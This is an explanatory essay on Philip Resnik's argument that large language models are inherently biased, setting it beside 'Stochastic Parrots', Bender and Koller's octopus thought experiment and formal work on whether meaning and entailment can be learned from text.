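# Philip Resnik's bias argument, "Stochastic Parrots" and other structural critiques of language models

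## Resnik's argument that language models must be biased

In the position paper *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025), Philip Resnik argues that harmful bias follows from what a large language model is, so engineers cannot remove it as they would a defect. Large language models are the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. By harmful bias he means, roughly, making a choice based on information that is unacceptable to use for it. Resnik is a professor of linguistics at the University of Maryland, with a joint appointment in its Institute for Advanced Computer Studies. The paper reports no experiments, and its first stated aim is to start a discussion.

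Resnik posted a first version of the paper in June 2024, when it was already under review. The journal *Computational Linguistics* received the manuscript on 1 January 2025, accepted it on 4 March and published it on 9 September. The published version adds a definition of bias, with formulas, and a closing section in which he answers objections to earlier drafts.

Resnik's argument belongs with three other critiques that trace the faults of language models and related systems to the way people build them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from the form of language, its written marks or sounds, cannot learn its meaning. A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned, in the paper that popularized the phrase "stochastic parrots", that ever larger models would absorb the prejudices of the web text they learn from. Other researchers found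 that methods meant to remove gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a computer, left much of it in place.

Resnik starts from the technical definition of a language model as a probability distribution over strings of words. The model assigns each string a number for how likely it is in the language. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it, so a language model can also predict the next word, and it can write by doing this repeatedly. Developers build a language model mainly through pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which they train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text.

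The model is trained to lower its cross-entropy, which is its average penalty per word. The penalty for each word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. That is 0.69 if the model gave the word even odds and 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. As an invented example, suppose that in some corpus "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" nine times in ten and by "he" the rest of the time. A model that has learnt those odds has an average penalty of 0.33 at that point, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives the two pronouns equal odds, so training pushes the model towards favouring "she".

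### The argument in five steps

Resnik does not number his steps, but the argument runs like this:

1. Pre-training makes a model match the text that people write.
2. A model that matches it well will have captured much of the latent structure behind it, that is, the unobserved processes in people's heads that give rise to the text.
3. That structure includes prejudice.
4. The distribution of words gives a model no basis for separating definitions, acceptable generalizations and unacceptable ones.
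5. Later training cannot supply the missing distinction.

Training aims to match human text almost by definition. The claim about latent structure is less certain, though it looks likely to be true. Resnik allows that a model might match the text through a process quite unlike the human one. He says only that it would be "shocking" if models as good as the present ones had missed the human process. Cognitive scientists who compare models with people rely on the same assumption, as does anyone who thinks, contrary to Bender and Koller, that a model can come to understand language from text alone.

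Resnik's proposed mechanism is generalization through indirect links. *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae rarely appear in the same passage, but each often appears with the word "outnumbered", so a model that has to compress its data can connect the novel with the battle. Such links then support further links, to a depth that nobody can follow.

Resnik says the text carries grammar and a rough grasp of physics, but also gender and racial stereotypes, extreme nationalism, and the habit of treating misinformation as equal to fact. Few people would dispute this. He quotes a 2017 study in which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan recovered human biases from bodies of text, both harmless ones about flowers and insects and harmful ones about race and gender.

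The argument depends mostly on the claim that a model cannot sort this material. Resnik illustrates it with three statements that are statistically true in the United States today: nurses are healthcare workers, nurses tend to wear blue at work, and nurses tend to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is true by definition, so it would be a contradiction to deny it of a particular nurse. The other two merely happen to be true. Nobody minds if a person or a machine uses blue work clothes as a clue that someone is a nurse. But if a party guest met a man in a suit and a woman in a dress and guessed that the woman was the likelier nurse, most people would find the guess inappropriate, whatever the odds.

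The example involves two distinctions. The statement about healthcare is true by definition, while the statements about blue clothes and dresses are contingent facts. Those two differ from each other only in what it is acceptable to infer from them. Neither distinction is visible in text. "Nurse" appears near "hospital" far more than near "theater" because of what nurses are, and it appears with "she" far more than with "he" because of who does the job and how a society values it. Resnik argues that a learner whose success is measured only by how well it predicts words has no way to tell these observations apart.

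Resnik grants that a model can describe the difference when asked, and can answer without bias, but he denies that its answers establish what its internal representations contain. He also grants that he has no proof of his claim that models fail to draw the distinction, and he asks opponents for a counter-argument or for evidence beyond the model's own replies. The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes, in a short note on the paper, singled out that claim as the one he doubted.

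Resnik doubts that developers can add the distinction after pre-training. Their main tool is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and further training shifts the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Resnik objects that the raters are a small group with their own biases, and that the method keeps the model close to its pre-trained state to preserve what it has learnt. RLHF may make some outputs rarer without teaching the model what was wrong with them. He believes the same is true of every other debiasing method in use, though he examines only RLHF in detail.

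Even if all five steps hold, they concern what a model contains and is liable to do, not how much harm follows. When a critic of a draft asked for evidence that existing safeguards leave real users exposed, Resnik found it surprisingly hard to find any systematic study of harm outside the laboratory. He replies that signs of danger in the laboratory are enough to delay a new drug. That is a fair argument for caution, but the size of the problem remains unknown.

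### Two formulas for bias

The June 2024 text used the word "bias" without defining it. The journal version has two formulas, and both treat anything that can be biased, human or machine, as a function that takes an input *a* and gives each possible output *o* some probability. Both also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Leaving out the symbol for the function's internal parameters, the general formula is:

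B = 1 / D( P(o | a) ‖ P(o) )

P(o) is the distribution of outputs before the function takes the input into account, and P(o | a) is the distribution afterwards. B is the inverse of the divergence between them, so it is higher when the input changes the distribution less. A judge who passes the same sentence whatever the evidence has a divergence of zero, and so an infinite B. This is prejudice in the literal sense of judging in advance. It is not blameworthy in itself, and Resnik points out that learning depends on some bias of this kind and that rules of thumb often serve people well.

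For harmful bias he proposes:

B_h = 1 / D( P(o | r_f(a)) ‖ P(o | r_n(a)) )

Here r_f(a) is the representation of the input that the function uses, and r_n(a) is the same representation without any information that is normatively unacceptable to use, such as a job applicant's gender.

In this second formula the inverse gives the wrong result. Take a system that shortlists applicants (the example is not Resnik's). Without information about gender, it gives a certain applicant a 0.5 chance of being on the list. With that information the chance is 0.8. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats, and B_h is about 5.2. Other systems that start from the same 0.5 compare as follows:

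| Chance once the system uses gender | Divergence (nats) | B_h as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | about 5,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.6 |

So the system that ignores gender gets an infinite bias score, and the system that relies on gender most gets the best score. The inverse also appears in Resnik's accepted manuscript, so it isn't a printer's error. It probably carried over from the general formula, where it is correct. Without the inverse, the divergence ranks the systems correctly.

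None of the five steps depends on this. Resnik made the same case in 2024 without a formula, and he adds in the journal version that the argument needs no particular account of harm. But the formula does show the difficulty, which is that someone has to decide what r_n leaves out before any of the mathematics can be done.

### The conditions Resnik concedes

When a reader told Resnik that he was making assumptions about language models that might not always be true, he agreed and listed some of them. He assumes that developers pre-train a single general-purpose model and use it for every purpose and every user. He assumes that the training text is a huge and essentially unsystematic sample of what people write, whereas a careful selection might produce less bias. And he assumes that the model gets no evidence from outside text. He says that if these things change, his conclusion that bias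 is inevitable could change too. Elsewhere he states the scope more broadly, saying that the argument covers any future language model that still learns from large amounts of text that contain human prejudice.

It isn't clear how much relaxing them would help. Photographs might give a model a better understanding of what a nurse is, but they would also show it that most nurses are women, and nothing in a photograph indicates that the model shouldn't use that fact. Selection looks more promising, but it can remove the wrong material. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) cite C4, a large web corpus whose makers tried to filter out harmful content and also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. To build a filter, someone has to judge what is harmful, which is the same judgement that r_n requires.

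### Statistics and norms

In June 2024 the linguist Mark Liberman posted an extract from the paper on the blog Language Log, under the title *Stochastic parrots extended*, and a commenter named Philip Taylor soon objected to the party example. He asked how an assumption could be inappropriate if the statistics support it. He noted that in Britain 91% of nurses and midwives are women, while male consultant surgeons outnumber female ones by about eight to one. A woman picked at random at a party of surgeons and nurses is therefore probably a nurse. Taylor applied the same reasoning to policing, arguing that if random checks find drugs or weapons more often in cars driven by members of one group, the police are right to stop that group more often.

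Resnik joined the thread the next day. He thought everyone, including Taylor, agreed that statistics do not license a conclusion about what *is* true of an individual, but he admitted that what is *likely* to be true was a subtler matter. He gave the example of bank lending, which is all about the likelihood of default. A bank still may not refuse a loan solely because the applicant belongs to a protected group, even if that group does default more often. A bank that did so would be using Pr(default | G), where G is the group, when it could have used Pr(default | G, A, B, C), where A, B and C are whatever else it knows about the person. Conditioning on G alone treats the group as the only thing about the applicant that matters. Resnik added that he had not fully thought this through.

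The reply has some merit, but it does not explain the norm, because a guess based on blue clothes alone ignores just as much evidence, and Resnik allows it. Another commenter on Language Log, Jarek Weckwerth, asked why such guesses should be all right for some groups and not for others, and Resnik did not answer. An earlier comment, signed Anubis Bard, argued that people who act on the assumption about women and nursing help keep the old pattern going, which at least explains why a guess based on a dress differs from one based on scrubs.

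Suppose instead that the bank uses everything it knows, including the applicant's group, and finds that among people with the same income and credit record, members of one group default slightly more often. The reply's complaint about conditioning on the group alone does not apply here, because the bank has ignored nothing. Yet the bank's decision is still harmfully biased by the definition in the journal version, which compares the decision with and without the forbidden information. That definition is stricter than the reply's standard and closer to the one the argument requires. Resnik left the bank example out of the published paper.

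Taylor's objection does limited damage to Resnik's argument. If the line between blue clothes and dresses is not statistical, a learner that has only the statistics of nurses will not find it there, as Resnik maintains. (Whether it might find the line in what people write about manners and fairness is a separate question.) Taylor also assumed that the statistics are sound, but a model matches what people write, and much of that is false. In a university interview, Maryland Today's *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says*, Resnik mentions the false but pervasive associations in text between certain groups and words such as "greedy", "lazy" or "thug". Those associations are a problem however the dispute about accurate generalizations is settled.

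Another common response is that people are biased too. Andrew Usher, also on Language Log, asked how a model that is only as biased as the average person adds to the total bias in society. Resnik replies first that we do not excuse a colleague's racism or misogyny because the colleague is productive, and that a model's bias is a property of its design, which people can change. His second reply is that human bias is familiar. Many Black parents in the United States prepare their children for encounters with the police because they know what to expect, and medicine has spent decades developing ways to catch doctors' errors. People have little comparable experience with language models.

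Usher wanted to know whether the bias makes matters worse. The remark about productive colleagues doesn't address that question, because it is a reply to someone who wants to excuse the bias. The point about familiarity does address it, at least for now, but gets weaker as people learn more about how models fail. Usher had also noted that a company can easily test a hiring system for bias before using it, which is harder to do with a manager.

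Murray-Rust and colleagues, who do not cite Resnik, raised a more radical objection in November 2026. They argue that bias is always a deviation from some standard. They accept the term for systems that make decisions, because the law or a benchmark can supply a standard. But they find no decision to audit and no standard to deviate from in the open-ended use of a language model. They would rather ask about a model's "positionality", a term from feminist theory for the position from which someone speaks. The term "bias" is often used loosely, and they cite a survey in which 82% of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition of it.

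Resnik's definition does better than that, since r_n is a standard, and for loans or shortlists one can say what it should leave out. That is much harder to say for a short story about a nurse. And if everyone speaks from somewhere, as Murray-Rust and colleagues hold, then bias is as inevitable in novelists and newspapers as in language models. One critic of a draft made a similar point, telling Resnik that he was stating the obvious because there is no view from nowhere, and Resnik was sympathetic. His claim still matters where people agree on which information is off limits and the model has no way to know which information that is.

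### How later papers cite the argument

Two later papers on bias cite Resnik, but neither discusses his argument. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites him and two other references in its opening sentence for the familiar point that models' biases often reflect their training data. It then studies the reasoning that models write out before they answer questions about social groups. Two models from the Qwen3 family gave a wrong answer that fitted the stereotype in only 0.72% of cases. This low rate is not direct evidence against Resnik, because his claim is about the models' underlying representations rather than their answers.

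*AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) also cites Resnik as background and offers a method for reducing caste and religious bias in the Indian context. A small model proposes possible next words, a second model checks how much each word's probability shifts when certain words in the prompt change, and the system keeps the word whose probability shifts least. The paper reports an absolute reduction in bias of up to 26.41%. The method leaves the small model unchanged, so the result does not bear on Resnik's claim about its latent structure. The measure of bias is also questionable. The test gives a model news passages with the caste or religion masked and counts each correct guess as bias, so a model that predicts Indian news accurately scores worse than one that guesses wrong.

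## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

The second step of Resnik's argument is that a model trained on text will pick up much of what lies behind the text. A well-known earlier paper by Bender and Koller (2020), *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), seems to rule this out. They argue that a system that learns from form alone has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They were responding to researchers and journalists who had begun to describe the large models of the day, such as BERT and GPT-2, as understanding language.

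### Form, intent and standing meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by speaking, such as getting someone to open a window. It is always about something outside language, which can be abstract, like a bank account, or imaginary. They define meaning as a relation, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that people can use *e* to evoke. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*.

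Each expression in a language such as English has a standing meaning, which is what it means in every context of use. A speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits what they intend to communicate, and the listener uses that meaning and the situation to infer the intent. In an example Bender and Koller borrow, "Never ask two China trips to the same party", the listener has to realize that a China trip is a person just back from China. Resnik uses the term "conveyed meaning" for what an expression gets across on a particular occasion.

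Bender and Koller say that text alone has too little signal for a system to learn either the intents or the standing meanings. They take no side among theories of standing meaning, but they require that it have an interpretation, such as a way to test a sentence for truth against the world. So relations among words, however rich, do not count as meaning. Much of their conclusion follows from this definition, because if meaning links words to things that are not words, a collection of words does not contain it. It is harder to say whether a clever enough learner could infer it from the words.

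### The octopus

Bender and Koller's thought experiment is about a learner that has only text. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time learns to predict B's replies. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

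O manages small talk, because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, but it has noticed that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Later, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O can't help, and A would discover the deception if A survived the attack.

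Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the bear problem. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly. They thought such sums were beyond any pure language model, but GPT-3 soon disproved this. In the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), Julian Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen got correct sums from GPT-3 and, after some coaxing, reasonable advice about bears.

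Michael does not think this refutes the thesis, because the octopus is an illustration, not a diagnostic test. Bender and Koller claim only that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose a system that has learnt from form alone, so a system passing any particular test is weak evidence against them. But if no particular result can refute their claim, it also predicts very little. Today's chatbots are a poor test of the claim because developers also train them on people's ratings and often on images, and Bender and Koller accept that extra data of the right kind could teach a system some meaning.

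Michael's more serious objection is that learners often infer things they never observe. Suppose O works out from the messages where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those words mean. If O then comes ashore and A demonstrates "light", "warm", "saturated" and their opposites, O can use "lavender" correctly without having been shown anything lavender. Michael concludes that O learnt the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Text might supply most of the structure of meaning, and a small "toehold" in the world could supply the rest.

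The text of computer code may already contain some evidence of what it means. Bender and Koller say that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub could not run a program, because it has never seen what programs output. But those files include unit tests, in which programmers assert that a function returns a certain value for a certain input. Bender and Koller reply that the developers would have to equip the model to recognize such tests. Michael answers that a model has to work out the function's value anyway to predict the rest of the assertion.

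In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much meaning a learner can acquire from assertions. Their learner may ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression keeps one value in all contexts, as in arithmetic, a finite number of questions is enough. If values depend on context, the task can be impossible. The proof uses a family of small programming languages, each with a hidden number M, whose programs check whether some number *n* is less than M. If the learner tries a finite list of values for *n* and the answer is always yes, it can't tell whether M is infinite or one more than the largest *n* on the list, so it will be wrong about some program in one of those two languages.

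This supports Bender and Koller, but only by a very strict standard. A single error on an enormous *n* counts as failure, and a person who could ask only those questions would fail too. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect natural languages to be, if anything, harder than code.

Recent experiments fit Michael's picture fairly well. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) compares which items different models represent as similar. Prompting a text-only model to "see" or "hear" moved its pattern of similarities closer to that of a model trained only on images or only on sound. Larger models matched more closely. This kind of match resembles the colour scales O had before the trip ashore.

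Whether a language model can learn meaning from text alone depends on what meaning is. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a text-trained model's representations are meaningless if meaning is only reference to things, but that they may carry what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents the thing it refers to. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the octopus thought experiment is most persuasive to people who assume that only causal or informational links to the world can ground a representation.

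Models that also receive images can learn to link words to things. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial setting with one symbol for a thing in the environment and an unrelated symbol for its name. The researchers measured whether a model predicted the name more easily when the matching thing was present. They found that this kind of grounding can emerge in training, but only with certain architectures.

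Adding visual training to language models has brought modest gains so far. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which visually trained models beat BERT on the similarity of concrete words, but were not significantly better than text-only versions of themselves on tasks such as physical common sense. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that entries using images have mostly failed to beat the baselines in BabyLM, a competition for models trained on small amounts of data. The paper adds that an improvement in meaning would show up only in tests of word meaning.

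### What Resnik needs from the dispute

Resnik thinks the octopus debate depends on whether a learner can infer the hidden processes behind text from the text itself. He argues that anyone who says it can must accept that a model will learn people's stereotypes along with their grammar. This argument works well against people who think models understand language, since they would find it hard to deny that models also learn the stereotypes.

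Resnik's argument needs models to capture a good deal of the hidden processes behind form. This seems to conflict with Bender and Koller's denial that form yields meaning, but those processes include much that Bender and Koller do not count as meaning. They accept that models learn grammar and similarities between words, and allow that a system might even learn a "deep syntax" of semantic relations from form. They say that models learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. A link between "nurse" and "she" could easily be part of that reflection.

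Even if Bender and Koller are right that O has no idea what a nurse or a woman is, O will still write "she" after "the nurse said that" if "she" follows that phrase nine times in ten in the messages. If B always wrote about some group with contempt, O will too. A program that screens job applications can likewise do harm just by learning a pattern that connects certain words on a CV with rejection.

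So Resnik could have claimed less in his second step and still reached his conclusion. The weaker claim makes his fourth step easier to defend, since a system without standing meanings could hardly identify which statements are true by definition. His account of how deep the bias goes can still hold, because indirect links such as the one between *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae are themselves patterns of form.

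Michael draws a different lesson about bias from the octopus. He argues that a language model has no beliefs, so it has no harmful ones for engineers to remove or for it to hide. In his view, harm comes from how people build and use the system, so debiasing the model "merely scratches the surface". Resnik also thinks debiasing is inadequate, but he locates the problem inside the model. His definition of harmful bias requires only a choice based on forbidden information, so a model could meet it even if Michael is right that models have no beliefs.

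### Standing meaning as a remedy

Resnik agrees with Bender and Koller that text alone does not provide standing meaning as such. Bender and Koller argue that text lacks the connection to the world. Resnik objects that word statistics mix what a word means with whatever people tend to say about the thing it names. He traces this problem to an extreme version of the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. The extreme version treats meaning as nothing more than distribution. Zellig Harris, the linguist who developed the distributional hypothesis in the 1950s, wrote only that distribution correlates with some aspect of meaning.

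Resnik therefore suggests that future systems represent standing meaning separately from conveyed meaning. Nothing in the standing meaning of "nurse" concerns gender, so such a system would represent the stereotype separately from the word's standing meaning. Resnik thinks this distinction, which already helps researchers detect bias, might also help prevent it. His example is a study by Dallas Card and colleagues of 140 years of American political speeches on immigration. The standing meaning of a word such as "Mexican" includes being human and coming from a certain country. To measure dehumanization, Card and colleagues looked for passages where the word conveyed something non-human, such as vermin or disease.

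Standing meaning does not separate acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones. Neither blue work clothes nor dresses are part of the meaning of "nurse", yet Resnik is happy for a system to associate nurses with blue work clothes. A system restricted to standing meanings would lose almost all its information about nurses, and a less restricted one would need someone to specify which other facts it may not use. Resnik seems to accept this, since he imagines people writing rules that forbid using certain kinds of information in inferences about a given thing. Separate representations might make such rules enforceable, but people would still have to decide what the rules are. Some prejudice is also part of standing meaning. The contempt in a slur, for example, is arguably part of what the word means in every context.

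### Can a model tell a definition from a stereotype?

Downes gave no reasons for doubting that models can't tell definitions from statistical generalizations, but there are some good ones. Text includes dictionaries and complaints about stereotypes. People also write about male nurses, but hardly ever about nurses who have nothing to do with healthcare.

Resnik's second and fourth steps are also in tension. If models capture what is in people's heads, that should include people's ability to tell a definition from a generalization, and their sense of which generalizations are unfair to act on. Resnik says only that models capture "important aspects" of the human process, so he can hold that they miss this ability and this sense of unfairness. But he must then explain why a model would learn the prejudice and miss the objection to it, when people write down both.

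A formal result bears on the part about definitions. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. "Kim is a nurse" entails "Kim works in healthcare" but does not entail "Kim is a woman". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that a perfect language model contains this information, given certain assumptions about speakers. In the simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then *x* entails *y* exactly when

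p(xy) = p(xx)

that is, when a speaker who has said *x* is as likely to say *y* next as to repeat *x*.

An invented example applies this to nurses. Suppose each speaker has 1,000 true sentences to choose from, and nine in ten of those who say "Kim is a nurse" believe that Kim is a woman. After saying that Kim is a nurse, a speaker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating the sentence. The chance of saying "Kim works in healthcare" next is the same, because everyone who believes the first sentence believes the second. The chance of "Kim is a woman" is only 0.9 in 1,000, so the probabilities distinguish the stereotype from the definition.

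Real speakers avoid stating the obvious, so the 2022 paper also covers speakers who weigh how informative a sentence is against the effort of saying it. The condition becomes

p(xy) / p(x END) = p(yy) / p(y END)

where END marks the end of the text. Each side compares the chance that the speaker adds *y* with the chance that the speaker stops. They are equal when *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself. Applying this by counting sentences would take about 10 billion sentences for entailments between four-word sentences, and about ten million times as many for ten-word ones. A neural model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but in 2022 Merrill and colleagues doubted that existing models did so well enough.

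They turned out to be too pessimistic. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using only the probabilities the models gave to sentences. It detected entailment well above chance, though far from perfectly, and on general benchmarks it worked better with models that predicted text better. But it mostly worked in reverse, with entailed sentences more likely to follow than the theory predicted, probably because people repeat themselves. In the text they sampled, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed logically from the previous five, compared with the roughly 0.001% that the theory allows.

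The reversal weakens the case against Resnik somewhat, because if high probability is the sign of entailment, a strong stereotype could look like a definition. These benchmarks do not compare definitions with equally common stereotypes, which would be a direct test. Still, the results make it hard to maintain that text gives a model no basis for recognizing what is true by definition.

They weaken the other half of the fourth step much less. An entailment test puts blue clothes and dresses in the same class, since neither follows from being a nurse. The 2022 paper has a more general theorem that an ideal model encodes any semantic relation that affects what people write. One might extend the idea to norms, because people write differently about guessing someone's job from scrubs than about guessing it from a dress. But the theorem gives no method for finding the relation, and nobody has proved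 the extension.

Resnik admits that he has no proof, and asks his critics for a counter-argument or for evidence other than a model's own answers. He hopes that Adam Bouyamourn's 2023 proof that, under plausible assumptions, language models must hallucinate might lead to a formal result about bias. He also doubts that testing alone should settle the matter, and draws a comparison with a new cancer treatment, where doctors use knowledge of the mechanism to work out which risks to look for.

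Resnik is right to distrust a model's answers, since a model can state a rule that its other choices ignore. But he claims that models have *no way* to draw the distinction, and anyone who claims that something is impossible has to do more than ask others to disprove it. The work on entailment also meets his terms, at least for definitions, because it offers both a counter-argument and evidence that does not come from asking the model. Michael warned in 2020 that distrust of a model's behaviour can become a "grand excuse" for dismissing any evidence.

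A weaker version of the fourth step is easier to defend. Michael notes that a model which answers factual questions might be retrieving truths, common beliefs or whatever encyclopedias tend to report, and that nothing in its training singles out the truths. The same goes for norms. Even if a model represents that it is unfair to guess a nurse's sex, it still lowers its cross-entropy by favouring "she" after "the nurse said that". Pre-training rewards it for using any regularity that improves prediction, including unfair ones.

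That is enough to produce biased output, but it makes Resnik's fifth step harder to defend. If the distinction is already somewhere in the model, later training only has to get the model to use it.

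## How "Stochastic Parrots" explains bias, and how Resnik differs

If a model picks up its prejudices from patterns in text, it matters who wrote the text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers who collect as much of the web as they can will mostly get the views of people who already dominate public life. It also objects to the energy and money that large models consume, the research effort devoted to beating benchmarks, and fluent output that readers mistake for the words of someone who means them. The paper lists its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", but Bender's 2022 lecture slides of the same title give the name as Margaret Mitchell and credit three more collaborators.

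### Whose text a model learns from

The imbalance begins with who writes online. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys have found that women and girls make up between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Harassment drives some people away. One researcher documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent the threats. Web crawlers are also less likely to find blogs with few links to and from other pages, such as those that some older adults in Britain and the United States write about age discrimination.

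Developers then filter the data they have collected. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out the web pages most similar to those in GPT-2's training data, so Reddit users' tastes shaped the new corpus too. C4's developers removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. The list includes a few racial slurs, but also gay slang such as "twink", so the filter removed pages that LGBTQ people had written for each other.

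Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views take up a larger share of the training data than of the population. Their figures don't quite establish this, because the figures measure who writes rather than what the writers believe. But they do show that the web is a poor sample of humanity, and that a bigger sample of the same kind would be no more representative.

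Text also goes out of date. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to write or update articles about earlier cases. A model trained on the older articles would keep the older view of events, a risk Bender and colleagues call "value-lock". They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. Companies now release new models every few months, so cost is less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2021, but much of the text these models are trained on is still old.

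Resnik raises the same problem for RLHF, since the raters judge by the norms of their day. Both papers use #MeToo as an example, the movement against sexual harassment that spread in October 2017. Resnik notes that American state legislators had introduced 40 new measures on the subject by the end of February 2018.

Bender and colleagues rely on earlier studies for evidence of stereotypes inside the models. One team found that BERT associates phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that texts about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction disproportionately often. Other patterns are harder to spot, such as when people write "woman doctor" as if "doctor" entailed not being a woman. This is very close to Resnik's nurse example, because in both, a fact about who usually does the job is treated as part of the word's meaning.

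Bender and colleagues do not think audits can find all of this bias. An auditor has to know in advance which groups to check, and auditing tools are biased themselves. Perspective, which scores text for toxicity, rates sentences as more toxic just for mentioning certain marginalized groups.

### The parrot passage

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes later in the paper, in a discussion of why people trust machine-written text. People who talk to each other have intentions, share some common ground and keep track of what the other person is thinking. Readers similarly form a picture of a writer they will never meet and use it to interpret the words. Bender and colleagues say that readers do this with a language model's output too, although nobody intended anything by it, so readers supply some of the coherence they find there.

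"Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance. In an interview with The Markup, Gebru credited Bender with the name and explained that anyone who heard a parrot speak in coherent sentences would probably be very impressed.

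The passage combines a claim about meaning, which Bender and Koller illustrated with their octopus thought experiment, with a claim about how models work. A person could accept the first claim and still deny that models work by stitching together sequences from their training data.

### What changed between Resnik's two versions

In the June 2024 version, Resnik rejected the belief that language models "merely mimic training data or stitch together surface forms", and added that the term "stochastic parrot", for which he cited the 2021 paper, had most likely compounded this misperception. In the accepted version, he still rejects the belief that models "merely mimic training data", but he no longer mentions stitching or stochastic parrots, and the 2021 paper is not in the reference list. In both versions, he then says that a model's power comes from generalization.

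In a Language Log post titled *Stochastic parrots extended*, Liberman wrote that the June 2024 version of Resnik's paper "extends ideas implicit in" the work of Bender and colleagues. That is fair about the starting point, since both papers hold that a model trained on human text will absorb human prejudice. But Resnik explains the bias differently, which affects what might be done about it.

| | Bender and colleagues | Resnik |
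|---|---|---|
| Source of bias | An unrepresentative, poorly documented sample of web text | Prejudice in what people write, and training that rewards matching it |
| Role of size | More data is harder to inspect, and no guarantee of diversity | More data and parameters allow a closer match to human text |
| Do models generalize? | They recombine sequences they have seen | They do, through long chains of indirect links |
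| Would better-chosen data help? | Yes, it is the main remedy | Possibly |
| Remedy | Select and document data, and plan for harm before building | Represent meaning and norms separately from word statistics |
| Who should act | Mainly researchers in language technology | AI companies, together with scholars of language and society |

If developers had a corpus with the same amount of text from every adult alive, the complaint about over-representation would no longer apply. The corpus would still contain plenty of prejudice, because prejudice is not confined to over-represented groups such as young men on Reddit, and Resnik's argument would apply to it unchanged.

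### Goldberg's objections

Yoav Goldberg co-wrote the 2021 work on learning meaning from assertions, as well as a study of debiased word embeddings. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (January 2021), he endorsed most of the paper by Bender and colleagues but objected to its focus on model size. Its subtitle asks whether language models can be too big, but he thought its concerns applied to models of any size, since a small model trained on racist text will be racist too. A higher parameter count also doesn't always mean more computation. Switch-C, the largest model Bender and colleagues list, was more efficient than some smaller ones.

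Gebru answered on social media that she and her co-authors counted the size of the training data as part of the size of the model. Goldberg replied that they had shown only that large data is not enough to ensure quality, and had given no reason to think that data could be too big. But "Stochastic Parrots" does argue that data can be too big for anyone to document. It also mentions one risk that grows with the model, citing a study in which larger models leaked personal information from their training data more readily than smaller ones.

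But Goldberg is right about prejudice itself. Bender and colleagues cite no evidence that a large model is more prejudiced than a small one trained on the same text. His complaint that the real criticism is "about any language model" could also summarize Resnik's position, although Resnik published it as an argument about large models.

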